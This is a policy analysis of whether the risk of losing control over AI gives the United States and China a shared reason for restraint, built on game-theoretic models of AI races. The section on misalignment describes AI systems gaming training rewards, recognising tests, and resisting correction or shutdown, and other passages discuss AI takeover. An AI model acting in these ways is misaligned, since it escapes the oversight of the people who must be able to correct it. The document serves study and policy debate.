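# Loss of control over AI as a shared interest of rival powers

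## The argument and what it needs to be true

The argument is that an AI system people could no longer direct, correct or shut down would endanger every state, including the one whose engineers built it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, therefore each have a selfish reason to slow or limit the most dangerous development, provided the other does the same. American leaders often describe AI as a race that one country will win, but the argument doesn't require either government to admire the other or care about humanity in general. The usual precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear dominance for decades and still signed arms control agreements, because a nuclear war would have ruined both.

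A recent American version of the argument comes from three researchers who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026: Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a former White House adviser on cybersecurity; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who once directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre; and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They spoke at two forums and met researchers, officials and people from industry. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) sets out the case they made in both cities: some dangers of AI are too large for either country to handle alone, and Americans give up nothing by working with China on them. They also write that they found a basis for structured dialogue. But they name no Chinese counterpart, so their account is better evidence of what some Americans now argue in Beijing than of what the Chinese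 government thinks.

Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, reaches the same conclusion in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* He starts with a chatbot whose task is to make its users happier, and a sensor that signals when it succeeds. The chatbot starts to flatter users and show them only opinions they already hold. Its training rewarded this behavior, which may benefit nobody. Wong thinks that far more capable systems with the same kind of fault could threaten human survival, and that Beijing and Washington should draw up a joint list of warning signs and keep it up to date.

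Other proponents make stronger or weaker versions of the argument. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), writes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat "may be sufficient" to bring rivals to the table. Agreeing to talk is much easier than slowing down a national AI industry. Brundage and Werner (2025) are more cautious in *America First Meets Safety First*. They call the common interest in human survival obvious, but they expect the two countries' interests to diverge over relative gains, meaning what each gains compared with the other, and they want commitments that each side can verify.

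### Loss of control, misalignment, superintelligence, decisive advantage

Loss of control here means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. No single definition is generally accepted. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions from laws, expert statements and research papers, and found that they differ on how capable the system has to be and whether people could ever regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers only cases with "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for cases where people could regain it.

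Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by how severe they are and how hard they are to contain. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" one is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction. The degree affects whether rivals share the danger. Extinction would by definition end every state, but a bounded event might cripple one country's power grid and leave its rival's running. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a framework for early warning, says that loss of control would most likely emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over social and economic decisions.

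An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the intended aims, and also the result when that work succeeds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how misalignment can arise. Developers train a system by rewarding a proxy for the behaviour they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Even when the behaviour looks right, many different aims could have produced it, so developers cannot infer the aim from the behaviour. Tests help less than one would hope, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested.

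The further step from misalignment to loss of control rests on the claim that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption. A capable misaligned system would therefore have reason to resist correction and to keep people from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues stress that none of this requires malice or consciousness.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. But the Trump administration uses the word, or the abbreviation "SI", for AI in general, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) both explain. So an official statement from 2026 about "superintelligence" may concern ordinary systems.

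A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state overpower all others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer this advantage only if two conditions held. Military capability would have to grow so fast that rivals could neither catch up nor interfere in time, and the new system would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. But a system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the country that built it, if the builders lost control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is. They argue that anyone who thinks the advantage is big enough to justify a race must also accept that losing control would be fatal. This is probably the most compact statement of why a state could have a selfish interest in restraint.

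### Five premises

For the conclusion to follow, five things have to be true.

1. Loss of control is possible and grave. If it is not, there is no common danger, and restraint gives up the benefits of AI for nothing.
2. Loss of control would harm every state. If the damage stayed with the country that caused it, a government could watch its rival's accident with some satisfaction.
3. Governments believe this. If leaders dismiss the danger as science fiction, it will not change what they do, however real it is.
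4. No state can remove the danger alone. If one state could make its own AI safe and protect itself from everybody else's, it would need no agreement with a rival.
5. A state that holds back can tell whether its rival does too. If it cannot, restraint means staking national security on the rival's word, and a frightened government will race.

The first premise concerns future systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, there is growing evidence of individual abilities that could undermine human control, but current systems are not yet capable enough for humans to actually lose control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report that scientists prepare for governments, lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the abilities this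 would require. It is still unclear how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human existence or that it poses none.

Belief is the premise with the most moving parts. It has to exist in both capitals, and each has to know that the other shares it, because a government that takes the danger seriously will still race if it thinks its rival does not. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make perception the hinge of their case for a moratorium on superintelligence: states act on the cost that they expect, whatever the true cost may be. (The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.)

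### Misuse and war are separate dangers

People who talk about "AI risk" often run together three dangers that give states quite different reasons to cooperate.

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system that works as they intend, such as when a terrorist gets its help with a new pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore lists crime, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. War between states is a separate danger. AI could speed up a crisis, unsettle the balance of power or tempt a government to let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues distinguish losing control of AI from triggering a war and from being overtaken by a rival, and they regard only the last two as familiar from earlier arms races.

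The three dangers have different sources and require different remedies, though they overlap in places. Somebody could deliberately release a system that nobody can control, and a race could make both war and loss of control more likely. Washington and Beijing can share warnings about terrorists and guard dangerous models without slowing their own laboratories, and a technical lead may even help. They can reduce the risk of accidental war by setting up hotlines and keeping people in charge of weapons. Loss of control would come from the most advanced projects, the ones that each government hopes will put it ahead, and restraint would have to bind those projects. A government could therefore sincerely agree to the first two kinds of cooperation and reject the third.

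So agreement on misuse or on military decisions is weak evidence of agreement on loss of control. Much of the writing on the subject doesn't separate these issues. Wong moves from misaligned AI to a proposal for tracking the AI agents of malicious third parties, and Greminger lists disinformation, robot weapons and biological attack alongside systems that escape control. Official statements also need careful reading. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the Chinese statement after the September 2026 summit in Washington, which mentions preventing misuse and, separately, keeping AI "under human control". The second phrase could refer to loss of control, but it also echoes a 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons. VOA describes an understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached two months after the summit, which is about people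 taking part in military decisions.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Much of the dispute is over which of two games the rivals are playing. In game theory, a game is a simplified model of a situation in which each side's result depends on both its own choice and the others' choices. A payoff is how good or bad a side judges a result to be for itself. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own choice.

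Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care most about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, since neither friend would rather leave and drink alone. The theory identifies the stable outcomes but does not predict which one the friends will reach.

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible to get ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids falling behind if the rival races. The only equilibrium is a joint race, even though both states would prefer joint restraint. In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each state prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races. This game has two equilibria,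 joint restraint and a joint race. Both states prefer joint restraint, but they can still end up racing if each fears that the other will.

A prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma differ in what a state would do if it knew for certain that its rival was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race, while in a trust dilemma it would hold back too, because winning the race alone would still mean risking a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence puts states in a trust dilemma; sceptics of a moratorium tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma. The value of the fifth premise also depends on which game states are in. Evidence that the rival is complying can be enough to keep both sides restrained in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it shows a state that it has a good opportunity to defect.

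### Who objects, and to what

Some critics doubt that the danger is real. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues read this as his reason for discounting the threat.

Others accept the danger but draw the opposite conclusion, that one side can manage it alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the leader could use part of its lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded close to this view in November 2026, when he called keeping American laboratories at the frontier the country's best defence, according to Folha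 de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. However, he was talking about attacks that use Chinese models, which is misuse rather than loss of control.

Bessent is also the clearest proponent of the view that the rival is a greater danger than AI itself. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported on a June 2026 speech, and *美财长大放厥词* (观察者网, 2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, relayed that Bessent ranked a Chinese lead above worries about safety or unemployment. He now speaks for a US-China dialogue on shared AI risks, so the ranking does not rule out talks. A related worry is that a race would lead even officials who know better to accept the danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing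 control" if the alternative were to lag behind.

Another problem is whether each side can trust the other's good faith. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to a ban on superintelligence, arguing that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in a Chinese state-run newspaper, warns that talk of arms control could serve to lock in America's technical lead, though it grants that Cold War rivals had a common interest in avoiding annihilation and that AI dangers do not depend on which country's company made the model. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem. Even governments that meant well might struggle to check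 on each other. Rendall and colleagues, who favour cooperation, expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible in the long run on widely accessible hardware, which would leave inspectors with much less to look for.

The evidence on these disputes is varied and very uneven. Formal models can show what rational states would do with given payoffs, but the modellers have to choose the payoffs. Theories of international politics differ on how much states care about security, survival and rank. Experiments and war games show how real people behave when they face a common threat, but with far less at stake than a national government would have. AI incidents and technical research bear on whether the danger is real and whether borders would contain it. The historical evidence includes the Manhattan Project physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the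 scientists who later tried to persuade rival governments that they faced a common danger. Official statements and surveys are evidence about belief, although governments have reasons to say things they do not believe. Governments' actions, up to December 2026, are harder to fake because restraint requires them to give something up.

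## What game theory says about two states that share a danger

The same two states can be in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, and sometimes a difference of only a few percentage points of risk determines which one they are in. The example below illustrates this with the author's own numbers, which were chosen to be easy to follow and are not estimates.

### A worked example

Two states can each race or hold back. Winning the race is worth 1 to a state and losing it is worth −1. A loss of control lowers each state's payoff by 10, whoever caused it. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance of a loss of control is p if one state races and q if both do.

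A state that races alone wins unless disaster strikes, so its average payoff is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p. The rival that held back averages −1 − 9p. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each averages −10q.

| Risk with one racer (p) | Risk with two (q) | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Both holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
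| 5% | 10% | 0.45 | −1.45 | −1.0 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 15% | −0.1 | −1.9 | −1.5 | 0 | Trust dilemma |
| 10% | 20% | −0.1 | −1.9 | −2.0 | 0 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

If the risk of disaster is 5% when one state races and 10% when both do, each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.45 against 0) or races (−1.0 against −1.45). So both race and end up with −1.0, although they would each have had 0 if both had held back. This can happen even if neither government is ignorant or reckless, and both know they are accepting a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

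If the risk is 10% with one racer and 15% with two, racing alone leaves a state slightly worse off, so it has no reason to start while its rival holds back. But it would still follow a rival that raced, because its payoff would be −1.5 if it raced and −1.9 if it held back. If the risk with two racers rises to 20%, the state would rather hold back and let its rival win.

In these cases, the shared danger removes the temptation to race first before it removes the reason to match a rival who is already racing. Racing first stops being worthwhile once p is above one in eleven, or about 9%. At p = 10%, matching stops being worthwhile only once q is above 19%. A state deciding whether to race first has to weigh the whole danger against the prize, while a state deciding whether to follow weighs only the danger it would add, because its rival has already created the rest.

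This order depends on the second racer adding less danger than the first. If the second racer doubles the risk, both reasons for racing disappear when the risk from a single racer reaches one in eleven. If competition makes both sides careless, the risk could more than double. With p = 5% and q = 20%, for example, racing alone is worth 0.45, holding back alone −1.45 and a joint race −2.0. Each state would then race against a restrained rival but hold back against a racing one. Game theorists call this chicken, after two drivers who steer at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. When the shared danger is this grave, a government gains by convincing its rival that it will not stop.

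### When the two states judge the danger differently

In the table, both governments believe the same numbers. Suppose instead that state A puts the risks at 5% and 10%, while state B puts them at 10% and 15%. B would willingly keep to joint restraint. But A expects to gain 0.45 by breaking it, so A races, and B follows because it prefers racing too (−1.5) to holding back alone (−1.9). One optimistic government is enough to start the race, and inspections would not stop it.

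Being more afraid does not help B. If B puts the risks at 10% and 20%, it holds back even while A races, and it expects −1.9 while A expects 0.45. If A knows how afraid B is, A can race with more confidence, so B has a reason to hide its fear.

Two governments can also make the opposite mistake. Both might privately put the risks at 10% and 15%, while each believes the other thinks they are lower. Each then races because it expects the other to, although both would have stopped if they had known each other's estimates. Of the three cases, honest talks would help most in this one.

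Published models mostly leave this problem out. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, assume that both countries see the gains and dangers alike. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a disaster as a single objective number. Both papers list unequal beliefs as something future models should include. The omission is serious because a difference of five percentage points in beliefs was enough to make restraint fail in the example above.

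### How much danger a second racer adds

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives the clearest treatment of this question. It models two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. Each player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 and causes an expected damage of r to both players.

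If the dangers add up, two such processes do twice the damage of one. Starting then changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. At r = 1/4, both start and both are better off for it. At r = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at r = 3/2, neither should start. No value of r produces a trust dilemma.

But perhaps recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody yet knows which. A second attempt would then add no risk. With r = 3/2, a player loses 1/2 by starting, whether or not the other player starts too, and loses 3/2 by holding back while the other starts, so the game is a trust dilemma. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between this case and the one in which each attempt adds its own risk.

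Conitzer compares the trust dilemma to a house with two flats, whose tenants both like candles and whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. A tenant with the house to herself would never light a candle. But if her neighbour is burning candles anyway, sitting in the dark won't protect her, so she may as well light her own. Conitzer finds it crazy that anyone would end up in this situation. His best explanation is habit. The tenants used to burn tiny candles, which did no harm, and when only big ones were on sale, each still expected the other to light them. Companies and states may likewise keep an expectation they formed with weaker AI systems, that everyone will push ahead.

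This matters for the most common argument in favour of racing, that the other side will build the AI anyway. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes that argument as a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer thinks it sounds more like his flammable house example, and he seems to be right. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state doesn't need to predict what its rival will do. Someone who says "they will do it anyway" is relying on a prediction, which could be wrong.

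Despite its title, the study by Abraham and colleagues finds that either game is possible. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the study defines as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c.

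A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. If this gain is more than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In an example made up for this report, A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. The gain is then 2, so a shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 gives a coordination game.

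The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival has already accelerated doesn't increase c by following, and it always follows. The RAND model therefore has no counterpart to the last row of the table above, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if catastrophe were more likely with two countries accelerating than with one. The cost covers misuse and conflict between great powers as well as uncontrolled AI, so a large c need not mean that loss of control is the main worry.

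They also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Caution is easier to sustain there if it brings good returns along the way and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Threats of retaliation can also help, but only if each country can detect that the other has accelerated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, extends its model to include accumulating dangers, including misuse and misalignment, and concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI.

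### What winning is worth

A government can fear its rival more than a large danger they share. Katzke and Futerman give an example that makes their own case harder to argue. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it expects China's project to end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that cares above all about its own survival regards those two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds the system because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% risk.

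So a government can understand that it is gambling with everyone's lives and still think the risk is reasonable. The choice depends mainly on the 20%. If the United States thought China would almost certainly hold back, a 10% chance of ruin would look much too high, which is why Katzke and Futerman still see a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman base their conclusion on two other dangers of racing as well as loss of control. A rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before the work was finished, and the few people in charge of a superintelligence might overpower their own country's institutions. Both make racing less attractive, but neither is a danger that an uncontrolled machine poses to everyone. A government could therefore accept the conclusion because it feared a Chinese missile strike, even if it wasn't worried about losing control of AI.

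In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show more openly how such a conclusion comes about. They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind and revise them one at a time.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
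| Winning brings less than they expect | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The drop from 2 to 1 in the value of a joint race reflects several dangers, including AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and nuclear instability. A joint race is now worse for both states, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone is still worth 4 and joint restraint only 3. People can easily miss this when they argue about extinction. A danger changes what a state would do against a restrained rival only if it lowers the value of racing alone.

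Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower that value from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Domination might require a wide lead, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. If AI systems began to improve one another very rapidly, the leader might get a wide lead, but it would also be more likely to lose control, and then no government would hold the advantage. They say that racing is therefore no longer dominant, which is true only of strict dominance. A state still loses nothing by racing against a restrained rival, and it still gains by racing if the rival races, so a cautious government could well decide to race.

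Only the last row is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach it by raising the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI, might also make war less likely, and could be combined with deterrence. This is the weakest step, since it counts the benefits of cooperation that the two states have yet to achieve as part of the value of joint restraint. They acknowledge that only the order of the numbers matters, not their size. They also decline to say whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would.

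### What a pause brings, and who is ahead

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state can be ahead of the other. The model has four main variables: the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard; the winner's advantage, which runs from nothing to winner-takes-all; how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1; and technological uncertainty. Each state either pauses or races. A win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and no risk if it paused.

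Roussel and colleagues settled on that 15% as a reasonable figure for catastrophe in general, though expert surveys do not give it directly. They note that median estimates for outright extinction are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%.

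The model has four possible results, which they call worlds:

- In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, because disaster would cost too much.
- In "Preemption" both race, because each fears the other's lead more than the catastrophe. This includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most likely when the two are neck and neck.
- In "Trust" they face a trust dilemma.
- In "Subversion" the frontrunner pauses, since it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

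The author again did the calculations here, using the paper's published formulas. They assume two evenly matched states, a winner that takes everything, and the lower of the two levels of uncertainty in the paper's charts. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too once disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If its rival races, pausing becomes the better choice only when disaster is about 8.9 times as bad. The Trust world lies between these two values. A government that accepted the model and thought extinction ten times as bad as supremacy is good would pause even if its rival did not.

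These thresholds change considerably with the assumptions. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the risk from racing is 5% instead of 15%, they become about 2.9 and 5.2. The lower risk makes following a rival less attractive because one number in the model sets both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains from it, so reducing the danger also reduces the gain in speed.

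Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, requires a large lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten if both states chose the same policy, and disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Then the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. A large lead can make the leader cautious, as supporters of American dominance hope, but it can also give the laggard more reason than the leader to take risks.

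Roussel and colleagues describe technological uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one state always wins it. The variable instead measures how far a lead or a short cut decides the race. The moratorium in their title is a delay that makes superintelligence completely safe, after which one of the two states still wins it. If the delay might fail to make the technology safe, or might go on for decades, pausing would be worth less than they assume.

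These models thus differ mostly in their inputs. In Katzke and Futerman's game, cooperation means that nobody builds superintelligence. In the RAND model, one country develops AGI in any case, and developing it at the baseline pace completely avoids the shared harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add peace and joint safety work to the rewards of restraint. Leonard Dung also co-wrote the seven-author paper by Roussel and colleagues, so the two papers' arguments for restraint are not wholly independent.

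### How sure a state has to be of its rival

Trust dilemmas differ in how much trust the two states need. In the worked example with risks of 10% and 15%, holding back is the better choice only if a state is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same. Holding back leaves it 0.4 worse off than racing if the rival races, and only 0.1 better off if the rival also holds back.

Katzke and Futerman are much more hopeful. They argue that a state needs less confidence in its rival's cooperation as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, so verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. Their illustration assigns 10 to joint cooperation, 2 to defecting alone, 1 to joint defection and 0 to cooperating alone. (The printed table gives these payoffs only if the column player's number comes first.) A state with those payoffs should cooperate even if it is only 12% sure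 that its rival will. The final payoffs of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, taken literally, require a little over 33%. All three games rank the outcomes in the same order, but cooperation would be much easier to sustain in some than in others.

The gap between joint restraint and a joint race matters, but so does how much a state loses if it holds back and its rival races. Katzke and Futerman's picture of states makes that loss very large, because they treat domination by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat in the worked example counts as a loss of 10, the same as disaster, and the risks stay at 10% and 15%, the game is still a trust dilemma. But a state must now be about 98% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, and few inspectors could provide that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman can reply that racing alone also risks war and tyranny at home. If those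 dangers lowered the value of racing alone from −0.1 to −2, the required confidence would fall to about 70%. The case for restraint therefore depends a good deal on dangers other than loss of control.

A state's conduct also affects what it can expect from the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a government that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, and so helps to bring about the race it feared. A table of fixed payoffs leaves out this effect. They also point out that a state that sees its rival racing has options besides racing or submitting, such as threatening sabotage or offering an agreement with sanctions for breaking it.

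### Whose payoffs they are

No one has measured any of these payoffs. The models can show what someone must believe to favour a race or a pause, but they can't show that Washington or Beijing believes it.

They also treat each state as a single actor with one set of interests. One objection to Katzke and Futerman is that joint restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries while racing alone is best for a government. The concentration of power they fear is an example. Citizens have good reason to fear a superintelligence that puts a few people beyond the reach of courts and elections, but an official who expected to be one of those few might see it as a gain.

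Less sinister motives have the same effect. In the trust dilemma with risks of 10% and 15%, a leader might give a disaster only half its weight because half of the danger would fall after she has left office. Racing alone would then be worth 0.4 to her instead of −0.1, and the trust dilemma would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the danger to the country is the same. Roussel and colleagues make the related point that US presidential elections, held every four years, can reward decisions that go against the country's long-term interest.

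Companies also make joint restraint harder. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what firms do and can always go faster by shifting resources away from safety. Joint restraint would require governments to slow down and shift resources towards safety, and to impose this on firms that have their own investors and competitors. A government might sincerely prefer restraint but be unable to impose it, and a rival that saw only that the laboratories were pressing on would have reason to race.

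## How racing raises the risk that states accept

The payoff tables in the previous section use a fixed chance of disaster, but developers control much of that risk when they decide how long to test a system and what to do if a test goes badly. Another month of testing makes a disaster less likely for everybody, but only the developer that does the testing falls behind. So two sides that fear the same disaster may each make it slightly more likely in order to get ahead, and neither gains a lead because both have done the same.

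### Cutting corners until nobody gains

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails to do so, everyone suffers a disaster.

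A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected utility of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. One in ten of its wins now ends in disaster, but its expected utility still rises to about 0.54. The other team's falls to about 0.41, so it also cuts its safety to 0.9. Each team then wins half the time again, but with an expected utility of only 0.45, and either could still gain by cutting further. Small cuts continue to benefit the team that makes them until both teams reach a safety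 level of 0.5. At that level, the winner is as likely to cause a disaster as to succeed, and each team's expected utility is 0.25, half of what it was at the start.

Teams cut safety this far because each counts only part of the danger it adds. If a team loses, the winner's safety level decides what happens, so its own recklessness matters to it only when it wins. With n teams and no information about capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues find that every team settles on a safety level of μ/(en), or on total safety if that value exceeds 1. The race is safer when μ is high, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

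The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. For instance, with the importance of skill (μ) set at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

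The result on information surprised the modellers. Ignorance is safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. If the teams know where they stand, the leader has to deter the team behind it from trying to overtake. For example, when the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, it picks a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2. Its expected payoff from winning would then be about 0.2, the same as from letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). The laggard therefore gives up, but the leader has accepted a 60% chance of disaster to deter it. With a wider lead, the leader could have chosen a higher safety level.

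### When disaster is worse than defeat

Armstrong and colleagues consider values of e only up to 1, where losing the race is as bad as a disaster. That is an odd assumption if the disaster is human extinction, and it produces the model's most alarming numbers.

Enmity, e, is the amount a team would lose by being beaten divided by the amount it would lose in a disaster. In the previous section's worked example, a state lost 2 by being beaten and 11 in a disaster, so e is 2/11, or about 0.18. At that value, with two teams and μ = 2, the risk falls from 33% to 12% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 9% if all capabilities are public. Two governments that hate each other could therefore still be cautious if they thought a disaster would be much worse than defeat.

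But if teams know only their own capability, the risk given by the formula for this race never falls below about 8%, however terrible the disaster. Fear of the disaster gives a weak team little reason to take more care, because doing so would mostly let an even weaker and even less careful team win.

### Safer technology, bolder states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that better safety research can backfire, even though it would seem to ease the trade-off between safety and speed. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the disasters it covers are mostly accidental escalation and the spread of weapons, with loss of control at most one case among several. Unlike the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, it assumes throughout that disaster is worse than defeat.

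In the model, two states learn about a technology over time. At each step a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt. If the powerful version's risk is more than about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait and, if the laggard catches up, deploy only the weaker version. If the powerful version's risk is below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage.

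If researchers reduce the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, according to a calculation from the paper's parameters. Each attempt is safer, but the lower risk also leads two cautious states to stop waiting. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who would have deployed the dangerous version anyway, and it ends once the technology is safe enough that further improvements don't change any state's decision.

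A shared danger can even be a reason to hurry. A state that expects its rival to be reckless may deploy its AI first, to end the race before the rival can cause a disaster.

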